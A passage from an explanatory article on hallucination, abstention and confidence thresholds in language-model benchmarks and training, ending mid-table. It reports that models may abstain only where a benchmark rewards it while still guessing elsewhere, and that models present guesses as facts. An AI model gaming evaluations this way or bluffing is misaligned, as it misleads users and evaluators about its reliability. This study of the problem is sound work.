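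Fable 5.1's accuracy minus its Net Score is the share of questions it got wrong, 68 − 46 = 22%. It did not answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. For Carbon, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%. The other figures in the table follow from these, to within rounding.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
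| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Unanswered or partially correct | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 24% | 7% |
| Net Score | 46 | 54 |
| F-score, counting partially correct answers as blanks | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A model's hallucination rate is different from the share of its answers that are wrong. Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 69%, but about 24% of its answers were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, tested at launch on the earlier questions, had a much lower hallucination rate, but 58% of its answers were wrong.

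Which of the two models is better depends on the measure. Fable 5.1 has higher accuracy, Carbon has a higher Net Score, and their F-scores are too close to separate them. With an error penalty of *L*, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*L* and Carbon scores about 59 − 5*L*, so Carbon is ahead if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon's eight-point lead on Net Score is too large to be due to chance. The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because with 3,000 questions Fable 5.1's score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

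### Leading by refusing

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about one billion parameters, seems to have come close to doing this on the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In September 2026, the benchmark listed it as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, 44, and Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

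A 1% rate alone doesn't prove that MiniCPM5-1B abstained on nearly every question, because a model that answered most questions correctly could have the same rate. But a model this small is very unlikely to have done that. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more accurate on these questions, and even Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right. If MiniCPM5-1B got 5% right, for example, it got just under 1% wrong and gave no full answer to the other 94%, which would make its index about 4.

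Gemini 4 Argon is a milder case. It isn't among the top three on Net Score, so it scored no more than 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy was therefore at most about 48%, and it must have left about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. That may suit someone who can look up the missing answers elsewhere, but the hallucination rate doesn't show how many they would need to look up, so it is useful only alongside accuracy or coverage.

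### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence in each answer, and its leaderboard reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. A low calibration error doesn't show that a model avoids bluffing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence each time. They also describe a model that never states a falsehood but has a calibration error of 100%, because it answers every question correctly with 0% confidence.

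Calibration error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, not whether the model should have answered. Two models might give identical answers, of which 20% are right. If one always states 95% confidence and the other always states 20%, their calibration errors are 75 percentage points and 0. Someone who ignores the stated confidence gets the same false answers from both. Replacing a wrong guess with "I don't know" wouldn't change either model's calibration error, as long as the grader marks both replies as incorrect and the stated confidence stays the same.

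Real models are unlikely to behave like the ones in the counterexamples, and a large calibration error can still be informative when read alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark, every model scored below 30% and most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that is right less than 30% of the time can't be underconfident by 70 points on average, so these models must have been badly overconfident. A later drop in calibration error would be harder to interpret, because models could achieve it by stating lower confidence while guessing just as often.

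### The weight of abstention in general indices

HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, the two composite rankings that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, had no component designed to reward abstention. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations, includes one called AA-Omniscience. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added it in version 4.0, when it dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests.

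In the current version, 5.0.1, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index. Accuracy counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. The Net Score isn't part of the index, so its 50% threshold doesn't apply.

The threshold that does apply depends on the model. Let *a* be its accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate, and suppose it answers one more of the *n* questions, with a probability *p* of being right. Higher accuracy adds 10*p*/*n* points to the index on average. The higher hallucination rate takes away about 5(1 − *p* + *ph*)/(*n*(1 − *a*)) points. The gain exceeds the loss when

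*p* > 1 / (2(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)).

For a model that has answered nothing, *a* and *h* are both 0 and the threshold is 33%. The threshold is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 100% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has so few questions without a correct answer that each further error has a large effect on its hallucination rate. Even replacing a blank with an answer that was certain to be correct would leave its index roughly unchanged. It's hard to think of a user who would want that threshold, which is an accident of adding two measures with different denominators.

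Carbon earns about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4, so Carbon's caution, even after accounting for its lower accuracy, gains it only about two points on a 100-point index. The methodology describes no credit for abstaining in the other eight evaluations. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%, counts only correct answers. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks, gives 0 to an agent that breaks a safety rule, but it also gives 0 to an agent that does nothing, because that agent completes none of its objectives.

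Even so, a 5% weight can influence behaviour more than it would if models couldn't tell the tests apart. AA-Omniscience's instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, so a model can learn to abstain there and still guess on HLE-Diamond. That would raise its index score without making it more careful when a user gives no such instruction.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives non-hallucination a weight of 15% in finance and law, 10% in healthcare and 5% in strategy and operations. The engineering and economics indices don't include it. The company bases its weights on how often each capability appears in a profession's tasks, whereas Chow's rule starts from the harm an error does. This may be why avoiding invented drug doses counts for less in the healthcare index than avoiding invented case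 citations does in the legal one.

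## Telling a model the scoring rule and testing whether it follows it

An open rubric states the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can calculate the confidence it needs before answering. AA-Omniscience's instructions leave out the size of the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues add the scoring rule to each question as a short note. Moon, who reuses their wording, gives the text for a threshold of 75%: "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct." When errors carry no penalty, the note is instead an instruction never to abstain and to make a best guess if unsure. A tester can convert an existing benchmark by adding a line to each prompt, without changing the questions. Kalai and colleagues recommend this for the main benchmarks.

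### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA. They asked each question first without a rule, then with stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested the consistency check from the previous section, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each table cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

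| Model | No rule stated, *L* = 0 | No rule stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

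It is not certain which OpenAI model the experiments used. The article lists GPT-5, but an unofficial copy of the notes to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. Both documents give the same total cost, $2,778.56.

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models when no rule was stated, but it raised every score when the rule was stated, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while scoring by accuracy alone discourages it.

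The results support a narrower conclusion, because at a penalty of 1 the check improved all four scores even when the models hadn't seen the rule. A hidden penalty would therefore also have encouraged developers to use the check. At a penalty of 0, Kalai and colleagues used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding both. The original check could not have helped there, because replacing an answer with a blank never adds a correct one.

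The benefit of stating the rule is clearer in the scores without the check. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the rule alone helped about as much as the check alone, and it needs only one answer per question instead of two answers and a comparison. Telling a model to guess also helped. Opus left about a third of the questions blank when it saw no rule, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

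The models did less well at high thresholds. Kalai and colleagues found that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases except one, but not by enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by leaving every question blank. Their selective accuracy was therefore below the threshold, with fewer than 75% of each model's answers right when the note specified 75% confidence and fewer than 90% right when it specified 90%.

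### What a model needs to follow a threshold

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. But a model could also score negatively if it estimates its chance of being right well but fails to compare that estimate with the threshold. These faults need different remedies, and an average score isn't enough to distinguish them.

Moon lists three requirements for following a threshold profitably:

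1. Abstention has to be an available reply. A model that treats every question as a request for an answer may never consider declining, whatever the penalty.
2. The model has to apply the threshold to a probability of being correct. It shouldn't just treat a high number as a general warning to be careful.
3. The model needs a usable estimate of that probability and has to use it when deciding.

If a model declines more questions after a tester adds a note about penalties, that is weak evidence that it follows the scoring rule. It may be reacting to the word "abstain" and not to the size of the penalty. Changing only the size of the penalty is a better test, and checking each question separately is better still.

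The question-by-question check detects reversals, in which a model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a higher one. If a model following the rule declines a question at a 50% threshold, it puts its chance of being right at no more than 50%, so it must also decline at 75% and 90%. No fixed belief about the answer can justify declining at 50% and answering at 75%.

| Decision at 50% | Decision at 75% | Decision at 90% | Belief that would explain it |
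|---|---|---|---|
| answer | answer | abstain | between 75% and 90% |
| answer | abstain | abstain | between 50% and 75% |
| abstain | abstain | abstain | 50% or lower |
| abstain | answer | abstain | none |

A model's average abstention rate can rise with the threshold, as it should, even if the model answers some questions that it declined at the lower threshold. For example, it might decline 20 of 100 questions at a 50% threshold and 40 at a 90% threshold. If it answered ten of the original 20 at the higher threshold, its decisions were inconsistent on a tenth of the questions.

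The check can't prove that a model follows the rule, since a model that answers everything or declines everything also has no reversals. A reversal doesn't always prove that a model isn't following the rule either, because many models generate text partly at random and can reply differently to the same question on different runs. The stated threshold might also change the model's estimate of its chance of being right, which Moon's experiment can't rule out.

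### Small models that respond to wording

Moon ran these tests on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training after pretraining. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure.

On 500 of the questions, Moon varied both the stated threshold and whether the prompt ended with the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates for the final version of each family and the average for all 12 versions.

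| Model | 50% | 75% | 90% | 50%, with the line | 75%, with the line | 90%, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 | 5% | 6% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 | 12% | 10% | 8% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when the instructions required more confidence.

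Most of the line's effect depended little on the scoring rule. When the prompt stated no rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Other changes in wording also affected abstention. At the 75% threshold, stating the rule as a three-point penalty led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, with no threshold, led to 55%.

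The models had little room to abstain more, since they already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because four other models Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold to 90% increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Without the line, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one reversal across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, and the worst model had reversals on 40%. Moon set each model to always output its most likely next word, so random sampling doesn't explain these reversals. With the line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%, mainly because the models declined nearly every question at every threshold.

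That behaviour could count as following the rule. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when Moon made it answer, it got 32% of those right. A model that estimated a 32% chance of being right on each question would be correct to decline them all at any of the three thresholds. Its mistake would be failing to distinguish the answers that were much more likely to be right from the rest.

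Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold when they didn't have to estimate the probability that their answer was correct. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule submits at a threshold of 50% and abstains at 90%. The 12 models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer and referred only to an unspecified quiz question.

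This suggests that many failures came from not applying the threshold, not just from poor estimates. But the responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't distinguish between these two causes for them. Success on the test also didn't carry over to real questions. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which each have about 14 billion parameters, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on it, but raising the threshold changed how often they abstained on their own answers by only about three points.

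Moon's findings come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of the comparisons are delicate, but the effect of the extra line is too large to depend on grading details. In a sample of 240 replies to the prompts without the line, the grading by a language model matched hand-checked labels 97% of the time. It is less clear whether the findings apply to frontier models. The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon's small models didn't. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a related benchmark, the four final versions again showed no detectable increase in abstention between thresholds of 75% and 90%. The wording of the note doesn't explain the difference, because Moon used the same note as Kalai and colleagues. Size and training are the likely reasons. The article by Kalai and colleagues reports averages and not decisions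 on individual questions, so it doesn't show how many reversals the frontier models made.

### Other experiments with stated penalties

In four other studies that Moon summarizes, most models partly followed a stated scoring rule. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but their choices did not maximize their expected score. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision by itself, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. That fits Moon's finding that models applied the threshold better when they were not given a question to answer.

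Kumaran and colleagues (2026) also found that large models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The effect was smallest in RiskEval, a test by Wang and colleagues (2026), where abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose. The models' stated confidence was still useful, and scores improved when the researchers applied a cut-off to it afterwards.

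In the *I-CALM* experiments, models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Some difference is rational if the tester changes both by the same number of points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an error loses 1. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%, while raising the penalty from 1 to 1.5 moves it only to 60%. Moon suspects that the presence of a reward affected the models more than its size, which would also explain why changing the number in Kalai and colleagues' note had so little effect on the small models.

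Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics problems. Abstaining was therefore always the best reply, and models did not have to judge whether an uncertain answer was worth giving. A correct answer would have earned four points, and choosing any remaining option lost one. To separate the ability to abstain from mathematical ability, they looked at problems that a model had solved in every run when the correct option was present.

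Even when instructed to abstain if no option was valid, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10% of these problems and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%. Changing the instructions affected how often models chose a wrong option, but changing the penalty had almost no effect. The table shows how often three of the models chose a wrong option on previously solved problems.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, without mentioning that all options may be wrong |
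|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |

The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it seems. With four points for a correct answer, penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 make answering worthwhile above 11%, 20% and 33% confidence, respectively. A model should abstain at all three penalties if it has noticed that the correct answer is missing, and choose an option at all three if it is wrongly convinced of it. Only a model whose confidence fell between 11% and 33% would have had a reason to change its reply. The effect of the instructions is more informative, and it agrees with Moon's results.

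### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, a program around it can. The model answers every question, and the program obtains a confidence score for each answer and passes on only those whose scores clear the threshold. This is the reject option from machine learning, applied to a language model.

Moon got the confidence score by showing the model the question and its answer in a new conversation and asking whether the answer was true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "true". These raw scores were far too high. Using them directly at a threshold of 75% gave an average of 0.65 points, on the scale where a blank sheet gets 0.75.

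The scores therefore need recalibrating against questions with known answers. Moon used isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with an observed accuracy and never gives a higher score a lower accuracy. Suppose equal numbers of answers have raw scores of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and 30%, 50%, 44% and 80% of them, respectively, are right. The answers scored 0.95 are right less often than those scored 0.90, so the method pools the two groups and assigns 47% to both. At a threshold of 75%, the program would then let through only answers with a raw score of 0.99, although every raw score is above 0.75.

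Such a program can't produce reversals, because an answer that fails a low cut-off also fails a higher one. It can still lose points if the recalibrated scores are wrong. In the next table, the gain is the average score minus the score for leaving every question blank, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns *t*. Perfect selection means answering only the questions the model would get right.

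| Threshold | Coverage, model decides | Selective accuracy, model decides | Gain, model decides | Coverage, program decides | Selective accuracy, program decides | Gain, program decides | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 0.025 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 0.008 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

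The models in this comparison had the "I abstain" line in their prompts. At 50%, the program did better for all 12 models, mainly because it answered more. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the program's choices were only two to four percentage points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. At 75%, the program's advantage was too small to be sure of, and at 90%, neither method scored much better than answering nothing.

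For those results, Moon recalibrated the scores on other questions from the same two collections. Recalibrating on TriviaQA and then applying the scores to PopQA did much worse. At a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by answering none. It also scored 0.071 points per question less than the models did when they decided for themselves whether to answer, using the "I abstain" line.

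When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious instead of too bold. It still beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50%, but there was no clear difference at 75%. The program was probably too bold in one direction and too cautious in the other because the same raw score meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. Suppose answers with a certain score are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA and 55% of the time on PopQA. A program calibrated on TriviaQA would give these answers at a threshold of 75%, but on PopQA they would score an average of 0.20 points lower than abstaining.

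An external threshold therefore needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask, though not a huge number of them. At a 75% threshold, OLMo 3, tested on both collections, scored slightly worse with 100 labelled TriviaQA questions than it would have by answering nothing, and slightly better with 200. Each answer also needs an extra query to get the confidence score. Developers can instead train a model to apply the threshold itself, which Moon tried on OLMo 3 with limited success.

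### Users who don't state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use, because users rarely give a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot when a shop closes, for example, doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. A model could follow every stated scoring rule and still present guesses as facts whenever the prompt doesn't mention scoring.

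Stating the rule reversed the order of three models in Kalai and colleagues' results. At a penalty of 1, without the consistency check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.07, GPT-5 0.05 and Grok 4 0.02 when they hadn't seen the rule. When the prompt stated it, Grok 4 scored 0.22, GPT-5 0.18 and Opus 0.14. The gaps without a rule are small, and the experiment wasn't designed to compare models. Still, someone who chose Grok 4 for its open-rubric score would be relying on an improvement that ordinary users wouldn't see.

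Kalai and colleagues argue that closed tests scored by accuracy lead models to always behave as if they were taking an exam. A student can guess in an exam and admit ignorance at work because she knows which situation she is in. If benchmarks stated when guessing was rewarded, developers could build models that guess in those cases and are careful elsewhere, without losing points on the leaderboard. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they changed the prompts given to finished models and not how developers train or select them.

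The objection is also weaker when a company, rather than the user, writes the instructions. A pharmacy can put a 99% threshold in the standing instructions its software sends with every question, and an open rubric tests whether the model would follow them.

When users don't state a scoring rule, a good model has to infer from the question how harmful a wrong answer would be. For example, Kalai and colleagues say that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They suggest that tests could measure whether models recognize such differences by using penalties that vary between questions and aren't shown to the model. The tester would then have to decide how harmful each error is, a judgement that stating the scoring rule was meant to avoid.

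### What an evaluator should report

An abstention rate or an average score can look good for the wrong reasons, so Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, including any line that names the abstention reply | One such line moved average abstention from 20% to 91% |
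| Coverage and selective accuracy at several thresholds, with the score of a blank sheet | Four frontier models scored below a blank sheet at 75% and 90% |
| The share of questions with reversals, and the share that change when the same prompt is run twice | Average abstention can rise while many individual decisions are inconsistent |
| The accuracy of the model's answers compared with an equal number chosen by a confidence score | A model can decline the right number of questions but the wrong ones |
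| Results with no rule stated | The order of three frontier models reversed when the prompt stated the rule |

Comparing equal numbers of answers keeps a cautious model from looking better just because it answers fewer questions. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 150 right. The tester then makes it answer all 1,000, ranks the answers by confidence score and keeps the top 200. If 170 of those are right, the model declined some questions it could have answered correctly while getting others wrong. In Moon's version of this test, the models gave up about seven more correct answers per 100 abstentions than they would have if the confidence score had determined when to abstain. But the result varied widely between models and changed with the grading method, so a small difference on this measure shouldn't decide a comparison.

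The evaluator also has to say what counts as an abstention. A reply may discuss the question at length without answering it or admitting ignorance. The language model that graded Moon's tests counted such replies as abstentions, while a simpler program looked for phrases like "I don't know" in the first sentence. One model's abstention rate was 20% by the first method and 1% by the second. Moon advises evaluators to state which method they used and to check their main comparisons with a second method they have validated.

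## Training models on scores that credit abstention

A developer can use the scoring rule as the reward in training instead of stating it in the prompt. Researchers can test directly whether grading causes guessing by training copies of one model with and without a penalty for errors and comparing how often the copies guess.

Early in their project, Terven and colleagues trained two versions each of three open models, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-14B (B stands for billions of parameters). They trained one version with binary grading and the other with their own rule, which gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for an error and 0 for an abstention, where *t* is a confidence threshold. Both versions answered 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA, scored by the second rule at thresholds of 60% and 80%. The versions trained with that rule scored between 0.13 and 0.34 points per question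 higher. On NQ-Open, a collection the models hadn't trained on, the gaps were between 0.18 and 0.45.

A model can close such a gap just by answering fewer questions, and this comparison doesn't include coverage. Five of the six scores with the penalty were still below zero, the score for leaving every question blank.

### How abstaining earns a reward

The training methods in this section compare a model's replies to the same question. The model answers several times, giving, for example, one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", and a grader gives each reply a reward. A reply's advantage is roughly its reward minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

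| Reply | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong (two replies) | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

Training without a penalty discourages the abstention as much as the errors, while training with the penalty makes the model more likely to abstain on this question. If two answers had been right and one wrong, the average reward with the penalty would have been +0.25, so training would have discouraged abstaining. In general, abstaining has a positive advantage when the share of right answers among those given is below *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the usual answering threshold, with *p* replaced by the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

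The same arithmetic explains why a model can end up always answering. Without a penalty, an abstention never has a positive advantage. It ties with the errors if no reply is right, and otherwise it falls below the average. Adding a penalty later may not help if the model has stopped abstaining, because the group then contains no abstention that could score better than the answers. Terven and colleagues point out that if all the replies are answers, raising *t* lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change.

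A model can also get stuck at the other extreme, where it always abstains. Every reply then earns 0, so the model has no incentive to answer. High penalties make this more likely, because a model early in training rarely clears the threshold. At a penalty of 20, a model that gets 80% of its answers right loses an average of 3.2 points per answer. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) as an example of training that collapsed into constant abstention.

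In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% about a quarter of the way through training, then fell to 10%. The model presumably recovered because it was still giving a few answers, and the right ones earned more than abstaining.

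### Changing only the reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1. An abstention also lost 1 point in one version and scored 0 in the other. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. Each cell gives the percentages of questions that the model got right, got wrong and left unanswered.

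| Model | Before training | Abstaining scores −1 | Abstaining scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Llama, from memory | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
| Qwen, with documents | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |
| Qwen, from memory | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |

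Giving abstentions the same score as errors almost eliminated abstentions in all four cases. This is strong evidence that a reward can cause guessing, since nothing else about the training changed.

Errors fell partly because the models gave fewer answers and partly because they better selected which questions to answer. For Llama with documents, crediting abstention reduced wrong answers by 20.1 percentage points and right answers by only 3.7. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced wrong answers by about 9 points, so selection accounts for roughly half of the fall. It also accounts for about half of the fall for Qwen with documents, but only about 37% for Llama and 23% for Qwen when they answered from memory. These figures compare totals, so they can't show how responses to individual questions changed.

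Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%. The threshold is 50% for a reward of 0 and 75% for +0.5. Llama with documents abstained on 15% of questions when trained with −0.5, 24% with 0 and 34% with +0.5. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 works best, but they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same rule that the zero reward trains for. If the test had also given half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would have scored 51.6 per 100 questions and the one trained with 0 would have scored 49.2.

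Two findings cited by Ravikumar suggest that rewarding only correct answers affects how models behave beyond the questions they are trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, although they compared only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available.

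### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics for each of five penalties. The last column shows how accurately the copy trained without a penalty answered the problems on which each copy usually abstained.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Accuracy of the penalty-free copy on abstained problems |
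|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 34% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 75% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. On the problems where this model abstained, the copy trained without a penalty was right only 34% of the time, so abstaining was sensible at a 50% threshold. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lost far more right answers per error avoided, nearly eight. That is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. The results may be slightly too favorable, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which stage of each training run to report.

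Training Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions produced a similar pattern. As the penalty rose from 0 to 1, 2 and 5, coverage fell from 100% to 54%, 21% and 7%, while selective accuracy rose from 50% to 59%, 76% and 87%. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.6% of questions. This is not necessarily a training failure, because the threshold for answering was 91% and no version had reached that accuracy even on the questions it chose to answer.

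The prompts stated each copy's penalty, but that alone can't explain these results. Before any training with penalties, raising the stated penalty for an error from 1 point to 5 changed the medical model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

The models sometimes abstained on questions they could answer. Mohamadi and colleagues reran the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 on each puzzle until it answered, up to 64 times. Its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% while abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so about four in five of the additional answers were right. The length limit on replies may have caused some of these abstentions, because the prompt told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish in time, and unfinished replies lost points. In a sample of 44 abstentions, the model gave time or effort as the reason in 59%.

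### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if users want many thresholds, so Mohamadi and colleagues trained one mathematics model on all five penalties. They drew a penalty at random for each question and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the copies trained on one penalty each. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall.

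That average suggests an explanation. A model that ignores the stated penalty has an expected reward of

Pr(right) − 3.6 × Pr(wrong),

exactly as if every question had carried a penalty of 3.6. Training can therefore settle on a single level of caution, and it improves on this only if the model discovers how to use the number. Both Moon and Mohamadi and colleagues report a similar result from Jiayun Wu and colleagues' work on behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning (2025), in which a model trained with the threshold in its prompt didn't adapt to it.

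In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, with prompts that stated thresholds of 60%, 75% or 90%. They trained one version with rewards based on the stated threshold and a second with the same prompts but rewards always based on 75%. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85%, neither of which appeared in training, reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the second. The first version scored 0.036 points higher on average, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the second version scored higher in one of the three training runs.

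Moon instead used supervised training, giving OLMo 3 7B examples of the right decision on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. When the prompt included a threshold of 50% or 90%, the target was an answer if the model's recalibrated confidence exceeded the threshold and an abstention otherwise. When the prompt had no rule or an instruction never to abstain, the target was always an answer.

| Stated threshold | In the training examples? | Coverage after training |
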